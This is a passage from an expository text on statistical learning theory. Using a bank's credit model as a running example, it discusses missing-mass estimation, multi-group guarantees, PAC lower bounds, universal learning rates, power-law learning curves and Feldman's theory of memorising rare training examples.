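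The hard distributions arrange the types in pairs, each pair half as probable as the one before. Within a pair, one type has a quarter of the pair's probability and the other has three quarters, but the estimator isn't given the assignment. Suppose the sample contains every type up to and including the first member of some pair, and none after it. The unseen types are then that member's partner and all later pairs. The later pairs together have the same probability as this pair, so the missing mass is either 1.75 or 1.25 times that probability, depending on the partner's share. The same sample can occur in both cases, so any estimate must be off by at least a sixth of the true missing mass in one of them.

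The proof shows that such a sample has a probability of at least 1 in 5,000 at sizes 13, 26, 52 and so on, doubling without limit, so more data never removes the problem. The proven failure rate is very low, but Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to optimise it, and it is a poor guide to how often estimates go wrong in practice.

The Good–Turing estimate becomes accurate in relative terms when the expected number of singletons grows without limit, a condition that Mossel and Ohannessian take from Ben-Hamou and colleagues. The estimate is the number of singletons divided by m, and the relative error of a count shrinks as the count grows. With 368 singletons, the typical relative error is about 7%. If each type is half as probable as the one before, the expected number of singletons stays near 1.4 for any sample size, so the relative error doesn't shrink with more data. Long-tailed distributions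 keep producing singletons, so their missing mass is larger but easier to estimate. An assumption about the distribution can also help. If the bank knows that probabilities fall by a constant factor from one type to the next, it can estimate that factor from the common types and use it to calculate the missing mass.

### Guarantees for a named group

The Good–Turing estimate gives only a total for the unseen inputs. A bank may instead want a guarantee for a particular group, such as self-employed customers. If the group has probability p, about mp of the m training examples belong to it, and these are independent draws from D restricted to the group. In the realizable case, a rule that agrees with the whole sample also agrees with these mp examples. The finite-class proof then applies to them alone and limits the error within the group to about

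(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(mp).

With conjunctions over 20 attributes, the bank needs about 500 examples from a group to get the error within that group down to 5%. That takes about 5,000 examples in total if the group makes up a tenth of customers, and 50,000 if it makes up 1%.

In the agnostic case, more data may not help the group at all, because the rule with the lowest overall error may do badly on its members. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) gives the example of a program that looks for lung cancer in medical images. Some aggressive cancers are less common than others, and a learner may lower its overall error by concentrating its mistakes on them.

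Rothblum and Yona introduced multi-group learning for such cases in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* (2021). The learner receives a list of groups, which may overlap. Within each group, the learner's error must be at most ε above that of the best rule in H for that group. The best rules for two overlapping groups can give different predictions for inputs that belong to both, so the learner often has to combine several rules. The definition covers only groups with probability at least some γ and allows the sample size to grow as a power of 1/γ.

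Tosh and Hsu built a learner whose excess error in a group with N training examples is at most on the order of

√(ln(|H||G|)/N),

where |G| is the number of groups. If each group has a perfect rule in H, a simpler learner achieves ln(|H||G|)/N. Apart from the |G| term, these are the rates for a learner that knows in advance which group it will face and trains only on that group's examples. With 1,000 rules and 100 groups, and ignoring constants, the first formula gives 3.4% for a group with 10,000 examples and 34% for one with 100. The cost of having many groups is real but small: *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) proves that a factor of √ln|G| is unavoidable even if H contains only "always yes" and "always no".

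If each group has a perfect rule, the list of groups can even be infinite, as long as its VC dimension is finite. Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, prove that a sample size on the order of

((d_H + d_G) ln(1/(γε)) + ln(1/δ))/(γε)

is enough, where d_H and d_G are the VC dimensions of the rules and the groups, and γ is the probability of the smallest group. If only one group will matter, and the sample plays no part in choosing it, their bound does not depend on the list of groups at all. Covering every group at once is harder. *The price of multi-group transductive learning* (2026) proves that it requires an extra factor of ln(1/ε), which the majority votes of the previous section avoid in ordinary PAC learning.

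Some of these results weight a group's error by the group's probability, so the weighted error must be divided by that probability to get the error within the group. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that the required sample size in the agnostic case is of order (d_H + d_G + ln(1/δ))/ε², where ε bounds the weighted excess error. To hold the excess error within a 1% group to 5%, the weighted excess must be at most 0.05%, so 1/ε² is 4 million. The corresponding factor in Tosh and Hsu's bound is only 40,000, because that bound depends on the number of examples from the group itself.

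### Bounds built from regions of the input space

Some recent bounds for neural networks also divide the input space into regions, but they limit only the total error. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, bound the error of an already trained network this way. Their general bound depends on how evenly the probability is spread over the regions and on the network's error in each one. It cannot be calculated exactly because those probabilities and errors are unknown. A computable version uses the number of examples in each region and replaces the local errors with the largest possible loss.

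Than and Phan tested the computable bound on 30 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images. For one large network with a validation error of 20%, the bound was 30%. That is close for a network this large, but by the ε/p conversion, a 30% bound does not limit the error in any region with a probability of 30% or less.

The general bound is also lowest when the network's errors are concentrated in low-probability regions. This makes sense for a bound on total error, but a low value is no evidence that the network handles rare inputs well.

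### Why there is no guarantee for each input

The smallest possible groups contain one input each. Ardeshir and colleagues consider this case with "always yes" and "always no" as the only rules. Both VC dimensions are 1, but the learner has to consider every possible labelling of the inputs. The group bound still applies, with γ equal to the probability of the rarest input. In the 1,001-type example, it takes about 99,000 draws to see every rare type with 95% confidence, ten times as many as the learner has. If input probabilities have no lower limit, no sample size is enough, for the same reason that ε cannot be zero.

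*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies the same problem for numerical predictions. Its example is a doctor who tells a patient to expect a drop in blood pressure of 10–15 mmHg. Split conformal prediction can make such intervals correct 95% of the time for any distribution. It fits a model to part of the data, measures the model's errors on the rest, and makes the interval just wide enough to cover about 95% of those errors. But the 95% is an average over patients, so the intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right more often for older ones.

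A patient would prefer an interval that is 95% reliable for someone with exactly their age, history and symptoms. Barber and colleagues restate proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that no useful method can provide this for every distribution. When inputs vary continuously, each exact input has probability zero, so the sample almost certainly does not contain it. Without an assumption that similar patients have similar outcomes, the outcome at that input could be anything, so the interval must have infinite expected length. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome at each input.

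For yes/no labels, the answer "yes or no" is the equivalent of an infinite interval. In the 1,001-type example, a learner could give that answer for every unseen type and never be wrong, but the user would learn nothing about the labels of 3.7% of inputs.

Barber and colleagues then try a weaker requirement: 95% reliability in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, without naming the groups. By the ε/p conversion, an interval that fails for at most 0.5% of all patients fails for at most 5% of any such group, so it meets the requirement. They prove that, with continuous inputs, essentially no method can meet it with shorter intervals on average. The extra width depends on how often extreme outcomes occur. If outcomes follow a bell curve around the prediction, going from 95% to 99.5% widens the interval by only about 43%. But split conformal prediction needs at least 199 held-out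 examples to give a finite interval at 99.5%, and about 20,000 if the groups can be as small as 0.1% of patients.

Intervals can be shorter when the collection of groups is limited. Barber and colleagues modify split conformal prediction so that each patient's interval is wide enough for every listed group to which the patient belongs. With n examples and groups of probability at least p, this works nearly as well as possible when the VC dimension of the collection is far below pn/(ln n)². For example, the groups could be neighbourhoods, each containing everyone within some distance of a given patient. With k measured attributes, the VC dimension of this collection is only k + 1. But if a patient has few close matches, a neighbourhood must be wide to reach probability p, so the guarantee averages over people who are quite different from that patient.

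## Judging when the shape of the distribution changes the data needed

The best distribution-free learners need on the order of d/ε examples to reach error ε with a class of VC dimension d, but far fewer are enough for some distributions. A bank has to know what makes a distribution hard before it can judge whether its customers are an easy case.

### Why some distributions need d/ε examples

*PAC Learning Lower Bounds* (Abernethy and Krusinga, 2015) starts with two simple distributions. If the d inputs of a shattered set are equally likely, a learner has to see most of them, which takes about d draws or more. If there are only two inputs and the rarer one has probability 2ε, a sample of 1/(2ε) draws misses it about 37% of the time. The lower bound combines these ideas in a distribution where one input has probability 1 − 4ε and the other d − 1 inputs of the shattered set share the remaining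 4ε equally.

1. As in the no-free-lunch proof, toss a fair coin for the label of each rare input.
2. Suppose that the sample contains fewer than half of the rare inputs. The unseen ones then have a total probability above 2ε, and the learner can only guess their labels. With probability at least ½ it gets at least half of them wrong, which makes its error greater than ε.
3. To see half of the rare inputs, the learner needs at least (d − 1)/2 draws that land on rare inputs. In a sample of m = (d − 1)/(16ε), the expected number of such draws is 4εm = (d − 1)/4, which is only half of that.
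4. By the Chernoff bound, the chance that the number of rare draws reaches twice its expected value is at most e^(−(d−1)/12).

When d is large, the learner's chance of an error above ε, averaged over the labellings, is therefore close to 50%. For at least one labelling, the chance must be at least as high as this average.

With d = 1,001 and ε = 0.025, the construction is the 1,001-type example, in which the common type has probability 0.9 and each rare type has probability 0.0001. The proof shows that 2,500 draws are too few for an error of 2.5%. A learner that stores labels needs about 6,900 draws to bring its expected error down to 2.5%, and the finite-class formula gives 27,900 draws for 95% confidence.

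If the 1,001 types are equally likely, about 3,000 draws are enough for an expected error of 2.5%. The difference between equally likely types and the hard distribution grows as ε shrinks. For an error of 0.1%, a learner needs about 6,200 draws if the types are equally likely, but about 173,000 under the hard distribution for that ε, in which the rare types share only 0.4% of the probability. The hardest distribution when the error must be small is therefore uneven, as it is for the missing mass.

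### The hard distribution changes with the sample size

The rare inputs in this proof have probability 4ε/(d − 1), so each value of ε has its own hard distribution. In *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*, Antos and Lugosi (1998) asked what happens if the distribution and the target stay fixed while the sample grows. The expected error as a function of sample size is the learning curve for that distribution. The classical bound is the upper envelope of all such curves, so it takes the highest error at each sample size, and the curve that gives this error changes as the sample grows.

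Thresholds on the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, …, for which d = 1, show how much the error under a fixed distribution can differ from the distribution-free bound. Suppose the learner answers yes from the smallest yes in its sample upwards, or no everywhere if it has seen no yes. For any fixed distribution and target, let p be the probability of the smallest yes input that can occur. Once that input is in the sample, the learner makes no more errors. The chance that m draws miss it is (1 − p)^m, so the expected error falls exponentially with m.

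The worst-case expected error over all distributions falls only as 1/m, where m is the number of draws. For a given m, suppose the input is 1 with probability 1 − 1/m and 2 with probability 1/m. The sample misses the 2 about 37% of the time, and the learner then has to guess its label, so the expected error is about 0.18/m. This is 0.18% for m = 100 and 0.018% for m = 1,000. But the distribution that was hardest at 100 draws gives an expected error of only 0.00002% at 1,000, because its rarer input has probability 0.01 and has almost certainly appeared by then.

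### Universal rates

A universal rate describes how fast the error falls with the sample size m for every fixed distribution, with constants that may depend on the distribution. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) proved that in the realizable case, apart from some trivial classes, the best achievable error falls at one of only three rates: exponentially, as 1/m, or arbitrarily slowly. The hypothesis class alone determines which rate applies.

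Every finite class has an exponential rate. In the 1,001-type example, the expected error after m draws is about 0.05 × 0.9999^m. The probability of the rarest types determines this rate, and the error falls by a factor of ten with every further 23,000 draws.

For thresholds on the real line, expected error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples. If incomes are spread evenly over a range and the learner puts its threshold halfway between the highest income labeled "no" and the lowest labeled "yes", its expected error is about 1/(2m). There is no rarest input that would end the errors once the learner saw it, because some incomes are always closer to the true threshold than any in the sample.

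A class has an exponential rate exactly when it has no infinite Littlestone tree. A Littlestone tree is a branching series of inputs in which the next input depends on the label of the last one, and every path must fit some rule in the class. Thresholds on the real line have an infinite tree because an interval can be halved forever, but thresholds on the whole numbers do not, because once 1,000 is labeled yes, only 1,000 thresholds are possible. A similar tree, with one more input at each successive level, distinguishes classes with a 1/m rate from those with arbitrarily slow rates.

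A class can even have an exponential rate when no distribution-free guarantee exists. Bousquet and colleagues divide an infinite set of inputs into blocks of sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each rule labels some inputs within a single block yes and all other inputs no. The class shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite and no sample size works for all distributions. But any one target has only finitely many yes inputs. If a learner labels an input yes only when it has already seen it with that label, its probability of missing a yes input shrinks exponentially with the sample size under any fixed distribution.

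The choice of learner matters more here than in PAC theory. For some classes with an exponential rate, certain learners that return a consistent rule from H improve arbitrarily slowly. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) shows that such learners have four possible rates, and the additional one is ln(m)/m.

For some classes, the classical bound also applies to a single distribution that stays fixed as the sample grows. Antos and Lugosi proved that for linear separators with k parameters, for every learner there is a fixed distribution and target for which its expected error exceeds a constant times k/m at infinitely many sample sizes m. They left open which classes behave this way.

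Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves*, answered this with a new measure, the VCL dimension v, which is never larger than a finite VC dimension. When v is finite, the best learner's expected error is at most

(a constant × v)/m + a term that shrinks exponentially.

The first term depends only on the class, while the second also depends on the distribution. No learner can improve on the order of v/m for every distribution, even in the long run. Whole-number thresholds have v = 0, so only the exponential term remains. For linear separators, v is of the same order as d, so a bank that uses them cannot count on an exponential learning curve.

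### How the tail sets the learning curve

When labels are arbitrary, the shape of the distribution determines the whole learning curve. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, considers a learner that masters each type of situation the first time it occurs. After m situations, the probability that the next one is of a type it has not mastered is the expected missing mass, the sum of p(1 − p)^m over all types, where p is the probability of each type. With K equally likely types, this is (1 − 1/K)^m, or about e^(−m/K), so it falls exponentially with m.

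Now suppose there are infinitely many types and their probabilities follow a power law, so that the k-th most common type has probability c/k^a, with a above 1.

1. After m draws, the expected count of type k is cm/k^a. It falls to one at k = K, where K = (cm)^(1/a). Types far more common than this have almost certainly appeared, and types far rarer have mostly not.
2. The types beyond K have a total probability of about cK^(1−a)/(a − 1), by integrating c/x^a from K upwards.
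3. Substituting for K makes this proportional to m^(−(a−1)/a).

The curve is therefore a power law with exponent (a − 1)/a. Novikov replaces the sharp cutoff at K with each type's actual chance of being absent, which changes the constant but not the exponent. For a = 2 the exponent is ½, so halving the missing mass takes four times as much data. It takes eight times as much for a = 1.5 and about 2,000 times as much for a = 1.1.

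| Distribution | Missing mass after 1,000 draws | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 equally likely types | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| The 1,001-type example | 9.0% | 3.7% | 0.0005% |
| Power law with a = 2 | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Power law with a = 1.5 | 9.4% | 4.4% | 2.0% |

The 1,001-type example and the power law with a = 1.5 are hard to tell apart up to 10,000 draws, but by 100,000 draws their missing mass differs by a factor of more than 4,000. A bank can trace its own curve by computing the Good–Turing estimate on random subsamples of different sizes, but it cannot tell from that curve whether the tail ends just beyond its data. If the tail does end, the curve eventually declines exponentially, though this can take many draws to begin. If the power law with a = 2 stopped at the thousandth type, the rarest type would have a probability of about 1 in 1.6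 million, so the exponential decline would begin only after about a million draws.

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, separate how often a feature occurs from how much error it causes before the learner has seen it. Suppose the frequency of the k-th feature falls as 1/k^ζ and its contribution to the error falls as 1/k^β, with both exponents above 1. The learner has typically seen the features up to a rank proportional to m^(1/ζ). The contributions of the unseen features sum to an amount proportional to that rank to the power 1 − β, so the error falls as m^(−(β−1)/ζ). If every mistake counts equally, β = ζ = a and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If mistakes on rarer features do more damage, so that ζ = 2 but β = 1.5, the exponent drops from ½ to ¼, and halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four times.

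Novikov notes that researchers found the exponent (a − 1)/a independently in studies of debugging, assembly and repair work and in theories of neural networks. The error of large networks tends to fall as a power of the amount of training data, but this alone is weak evidence of a long tail. Novikov shows that differences between learners, or between the speeds at which parts of an optimisation converge, can produce the same shape of curve. The model also leaves out generalisation from one situation to another, so it suits arbitrary labels better than classes such as conjunctions.

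### What it is worth to know the distribution

Suppose that the bank knows D exactly, perhaps because it has millions of credit histories without labels. Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai worked out when a class is learnable under one known distribution. Kulkarni (1989), in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*, restates their theorem in terms of covers. An ε-cover is a list of rules such that every rule in H disagrees with some rule on the list with probability at most ε under D. A class is learnable under D exactly when it has a finite ε-cover for every ε. If N is the size of the smallest ε/2-cover,

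m = (32/ε) ln(N/δ)

examples are enough for a learner that returns the rule on the list with the fewest mistakes.

Two rules are interchangeable in a cover if they differ only on a rare region, so a learner that knows D can decide in advance which differences to ignore. For income thresholds, 20 thresholds at evenly spaced percentiles form a 0.025-cover. In the 1,001-type example, two rules that disagree about the common type form a 0.1-cover of all 2^1001 labellings.

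In Kulkarni's own, more extreme example, the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each rule answers yes on a finite set of numbers and no elsewhere, except for one rule that always answers yes. The VC dimension is infinite, but every finite set has probability zero, so "always yes" and any one of the other rules cover the class. A learner that knows D therefore needs only one example. If the target is "always yes", a learner that merely returns a rule consistent with its sample may choose the one that answers yes only on the numbers in the sample. However large the sample, that rule is wrong on almost every new input.

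Knowing D does not help in the hardest cases. Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019), in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, note that the distribution behind the d/ε lower bound does not depend on the learner, so a learner that knew it would still need as many labelled examples. Knowing D may also be unnecessary when the distribution is easy. In the 1,001-type example with ε = 0.1, a learner that stores labels reaches its target as soon as it sees the common type, whether or not it knows that type's probability.

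Unlabelled data help when D is easy but a learner cannot tell what makes it easy from a few labelled examples. Golovnev and colleagues prove this for projections, which are rules that repeat one of n yes/no attributes. In their distributions, one attribute is a fair coin toss and each of the others is yes with a small probability ε. Any two of these rare attributes almost always agree, so a learner that knows D only has to compare the coin-toss attribute with any one of the others. The number of labelled examples it needs doesn't depend on n.

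Without that knowledge, a learner may be unable to distinguish the target from attributes that match the labels by chance. Suppose there are a million attributes, ε = 0.01, and the target is the coin-toss attribute. If four labelled examples contain two yeses and two noes, about 98 of the other attributes will match all four labels by chance. A learner with unlabelled data could immediately identify the coin-toss attribute. Golovnev and colleagues prove that under some of these distributions a learner without such data needs on the order of log n times as many labelled examples. They also prove that unlabelled data give no such saving for the class of all possible labellings, because a learner cannot infer an unseen type's label from how common the type is. Darnstädt and colleagues had earlier shown that the saving for any class is at most a factor of order d.

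Training examples also give learners some information about D. In *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?*, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2023) prove that a class is PAC learnable in the distribution-free sense exactly when unlabelled examples are enough to estimate how often two rules disagree, for all pairs of rules at once. A learner can make these estimates without knowing the probability of each input. In the 1,001-type example, two rules that differ on one rare type disagree with probability 0.0001, so an estimate of zero is accurate enough for any larger ε.

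The equivalence no longer holds if the bank knows only that D belongs to some family of distributions. Benedek and Itai conjectured that a class is learnable over a family if a single limit on the size of its covers holds for every distribution in the family, but Dudley, Kulkarni and others later found a counterexample. Hopkins and colleagues show that the learner must be able to estimate most disagreements, but this is not always enough. If the limit on covers holds and the learner also knows which of its estimates are good, the class is learnable, but some classes are learnable even when the learner cannot know this. No condition that is both necessary and sufficient is known.

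### Ruling out distributions that nothing could generate

A PAC learner must succeed even under distributions that no practical process could sample from. In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) require the distribution to be samplable, meaning that a circuit of reasonable size can turn random bits into draws from it. They construct a class that needs exponentially many examples in the standard PAC model but only polynomially many under samplable distributions.

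The construction relies on an evasive set E, an exponentially large set of bit strings that small circuits can rarely output. A circuit of size s can always memorise a few members of E and output those. Blanc, Koch and colleagues show that, for a suitable E, each such circuit outputs all but some k members of E with a total probability below ε, where k is on the order of (s log s)/ε.

One can prove that such a set exists by choosing E at random. If a distribution is spread evenly over many strings, the chance that a sparse random set contains a share ε of its probability is exponentially small, and there are few enough circuits of size s for a union bound to cover them all. If a distribution is concentrated on a few strings, those strings can be the k exceptions.

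The rules in the class label the members of E arbitrarily and answer no everywhere else, so the class shatters E and its VC dimension is exponentially large. Under a samplable distribution, a learner can store the labels in its sample and answer no to everything new. Its mistakes on members of E outside the k exceptions have a total probability below ε. By the limit in the previous section, the k exceptions have an expected missing mass of at most k/(em) after m draws, so k/ε draws reduce it below 0.4ε.

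This result removes one kind of rare input, the kind that matters only if a sampler can produce inputs in E. Ordinary rare inputs remain, because a short program can generate the 1,001-type distribution, or the uniform distribution over all 100-bit strings, in which every input is extremely rare. The benefit can also disappear abruptly. Blanc, Koch and colleagues show that, for other classes, polynomially many examples are enough when the generator has size s, but exponentially many are needed when it is larger by a factor of roughly n log s, where n is the length of the strings. To benefit from such results, a bank would need a reliable limit on the complexity of the process that produces its customers.

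### Building up from simple distributions

Shape can also affect computing time. Many simple classes are hard to learn in the distribution-free sense because a hard problem such as factoring can be encoded in D. Fast learners exist for some of these classes if the attributes are independent, but real attributes rarely are. *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2025) extends such learners to distributions that decompose into simple pieces. For example, the attributes in a bank's data might be correlated overall but independent within each of four groups defined by employment and home ownership. Two yes/no questions separate the groups, so this distribution has a decomposition of depth 2.

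The method draws a training sample and a test sample. For each candidate way of dividing the inputs, it runs the simple learner separately on each part of the training sample and combines the rules. It then returns the combination with the fewest mistakes on the test sample. For a decomposition of depth k over n attributes, the method uses 2^O(k) · poly(n) examples and runs in time n^O(k).

An earlier method first learned the decomposition. For this, it had to request examples from chosen subsets of the inputs, however improbable D made them. Blanc, Lange and colleagues prove that ordinary random examples do not contain enough information to learn the decomposition. The new method skips this step because a decomposition that differs from the true one can still lead to accurate predictions.

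### Entropy as a measure of shape

A single number for unevenness would make it easier to compare distributions. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, use Rényi entropy, whose exponential can be read as an effective number of types:

effective number = (the sum of p^α over all types)^(1/(1−α)).

The effective number of types equals the actual number for every α if all types are equally likely. For uneven distributions it depends heavily on α, which controls how much rare types count. In the 1,001-type example, the effective number is 1,001 for α = 0, about 120 for α = ½, and 2.8 in the limit as α approaches 1.

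Suzuki and Wang bound the gap between a rule's error on the sample and its true error using only this entropy and the sample size. The bound holds for any deterministic learner that ignores the order of its examples, regardless of how many rules it can choose from. For power-law distributions, it shrinks roughly as the square root of the missing mass, which falls as m^(−(a−1)/a). The bound also offers an explanation for why a network that generalises well from correct labels fails when the labels are random. With ten possible labels, randomising them multiplies the effective number of data points by ten.

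The bound is too loose for choosing a sample size. For the 1,001-type example with 10,000 draws and 95% confidence, it is about 139%, and reducing it to 5% takes more than 400 million draws. The figures are the same when the 1,001 types are equally likely, because unevenness lowers the bound only if many types have expected counts below one. Suzuki and Wang also prove a matching no-free-lunch theorem, but the hard distribution in their proof is again uniform, so the theorem does not show how much data a particular uneven distribution requires. They acknowledge that estimating the entropy reliably would take at least as much data as learning.

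### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Bousquet and colleagues argued in 2020 that PAC theory is too pessimistic to explain machine learning in practice. A practitioner faces one distribution and can keep collecting data, while the PAC bound allows the worst-case distribution to change with the sample size. They cite experiments by Cohn and Tesauro from the early 1990s in which error fell much faster than the theory predicted. Hopkins and colleagues add that the traditional lower bounds rely on contrived distributions.

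The criticism fairly describes typical learning curves, but a bank that does not know D cannot work out a sample size from a universal rate. The same is true of Hanneke and Moran's agnostic result. With whole-number thresholds, the learning curve is certain to be exponential, yet the error at any given sample size m may still be as high as about 0.18/m.

Measuring the curve helps only partly. If the bank had 1,001 equally likely types of customer and one further type with probability one in a million, the measured error would fall exponentially and appear to be heading for zero. But the rare type would keep the expected error near 0.00005% until the sample approached a million customers, and a curve measured up to 10,000 would not show this.

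The essential feature of the hard distribution, a large group of types that each have a probability near 1/m, also occurs in more natural distributions. A power law has such a group at every sample size, because as the sample grows and 1/m shrinks, there are rarer types with probabilities near the new value. It is less realistic to assume that the labels of those types are unrelated to everything the learner has seen. The worst case is therefore a reasonable guide when the tail is long and its labels are hard to predict from other examples. It is likely to be too pessimistic when the input types are few and all fairly common, or when a simple rule covers both common and rare inputs.

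A learner can sometimes have both kinds of guarantee. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, study numerical prediction with squared error, where the learner starts from M given rules and sees m examples. The best possible worst-case excess error is of order ln(M)/m, but a learner that returns just one of the M rules can do no better than order √(ln(M)/m) in the worst case. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, these errors are 0.07% and 2.6%. Returning the rule with the lowest error on the sample gives exponential curves for every fixed distribution but only the weaker worst-case rate. Several methods that combine rules achieve the best worst-case rate but not exponential curves for every fixed distribution. Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that one such method, Q-aggregation, achieves both for any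 finite set of rules. For countably infinite sets, they prove that no method can do so in general, and that a faster guarantee of one kind requires a weaker guarantee of the other.

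## Deciding what to do with inputs seen only once

The sample in the 1,001-type example contains about 368 singletons (types seen once), and the learner stores their labels along with all the others. If it ignored those labels and flipped a coin, as it does for unseen types, its expected error would double from 1.84% to 3.68%, because the singletons and the unseen types each have a total probability of about 3.7%.

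The label of an input seen only once is useful if that type of input has a probability of about 1/m, where m is the sample size, but almost useless if the type is much rarer. Suppose that 5,000 moderately rare types, each with probability 1 in 10,000, make up half of the distribution, and 50 million outliers, each with probability 1 in 100 million, make up the other half. A sample of 10,000 inputs then contains about 1,840 moderately rare types that appear exactly once and about 5,000 outliers. Each of these moderately rare types has a 63% chance of appearing again in the next 10,000 inputs, while each outlier has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The learner cannot tell them apart because it has seen each exactly once.

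Feldman (2019) uses a distribution of this kind in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* to explain why accurate learners fit labels that look useless. A learner that knew D could ignore the outliers and lose almost no accuracy, but one that does not know D has to store all 6,840 labels to benefit from 1,840 of them. Distribution-free bounds do not help with this choice, because they must also hold when all 50 million types are equally likely. In that case the error is close to 50% whatever the learner does with its singletons.

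### What an unfitted singleton costs

In Feldman's model there are N types of input. Each type gets a frequency drawn at random from a fixed list, and the frequencies are then scaled to add up to one. A separate random process sets the labels, so a type's label carries no information about its frequency. Feldman averages the error over all this randomness instead of taking the worst case, and compares each learner with the best possible learner for the same problem. If labels are free of noise, the theorem states that

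expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that the learned rule gets wrong),

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(m−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(m−1)]

and α is the probability of a randomly chosen type.

The quantity τ₁ is the expected probability of a type that has appeared exactly once. A type with probability α appears in one particular draw and in no other with probability α(1 − α)^(m−1). By Bayes' rule, τ₁ is the average of α weighted by these probabilities. In the mixed example, 27% of the types seen once are moderately rare, so τ₁ is about 0.27/m.

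The proof sums, over all types, each type's probability times the chance that the rule is wrong about it. Because labels and frequencies are independent, each type's probability can be replaced by its expected value given the sample, which is τ₁ for every singleton. Each singleton a learner gets wrong therefore adds τ₁ to its expected error. For unseen types, no learner can do better than predict the most likely label. The best learner thus fits every label in its sample, which it can do without knowing the list of frequencies.

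Feldman's main numerical example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common type has probability proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 types and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/m and about 17% of the examples are singletons. If there are ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses on singletons gets 90% of them wrong. Its excess error is 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47, or about 7%, and even the best learner has an error of 15%. With yes/no labels, the excess is 4% and the unavoidable error is 8.5%.

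Ignoring the singletons adds much error only if types with probabilities near 1/m make up a substantial share of the distribution. Feldman proves that if there is a wide enough gap in the frequencies around 1/m, ignoring them adds almost no error, however many there are. A bank can check this from its sample, because the total probability of the types seen once is roughly the share of draws whose type appears exactly twice, by reasoning like that behind the Good–Turing estimate. In the 1,001-type example, about 184 types appear twice and account for 368 of the 10,000 draws, which gives the correct figure of 3.7%. This estimates the singletons' total probability but doesn't show which of them matter.

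### When fitting means memorising

A learner can fit a label without memorising it if the other examples already determine the answer. Feldman defines the memorisation of example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, as

Pr[a rule trained on the whole sample predicts yᵢ for xᵢ] − Pr[a rule trained without example i does so].

The probabilities are taken over any random choices the learner makes. In the 1,001-type example, the learner is certain to label a singleton correctly if it was trained on that example and has a 50% chance if it wasn't, so the memorisation value is ½. For a type seen twice, the value is zero. The average memorisation value over the sample equals the learner's accuracy on training examples minus its accuracy on new ones, apart from a negligible difference in sample size. A learner with a large gap between the two accuracies must therefore have memorised many labels.

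Feldman's conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that the learner cannot predict a singleton's label well from the rest of the sample, either because the rest of the sample lacks the information or because finding the pattern would take too much computation. This assumption holds for arbitrary labels but often fails for classes such as conjunctions.

The second assumption is that learning one example's label changes the predictions for similar inputs. When every credit history is unique, fitting one helps only if it improves predictions for other customers of the same kind. Feldman calls this effect coupling and multiplies the error added by an unfitted singleton by the strength of the coupling. Nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the label of the most similar training example, have strong coupling when the members of each group closely resemble one another. Feldman also proves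 strong coupling for some linear classifiers with very many attributes, but only argues that it is likely for neural networks.

### The experimental test

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for these effects in image classifiers. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits), with each network trained on a random 70% of the data. For any image, they could then compare the networks trained with it to those trained without it. Measuring memorisation directly would have meant retraining a network many times without each example, which would take millions of training runs for 50,000 images.

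About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorisation values of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images, even though they included mislabelled and ambiguous images as well as correctly labelled but unusual ones.

Feldman and Zhang also searched for pairs in which one memorised training image made a network much more accurate on one test image of the same class. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 of its 10,000 test images. Of those 888, 774 were each paired with only one training image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

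Feldman and Zhang had selected the 888 images for their dependence on the removed images, so a large drop in accuracy on them was expected. The more informative result is that accuracy on the other test images hardly changed, which fits the theory's picture of a singleton that helps only its own small group. Some of the pairs are artefacts, because the strongest influences almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, but more than 80% of the influences were weaker. The experiment measures memorisation by particular networks, so it cannot show that a better learner would need to memorise the same images.

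### Memorising details that do not matter

A learner may have to keep much more about a singleton than its label. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, study problems in which a learner must encode nearly everything about many of its singletons, including details irrelevant to the task.

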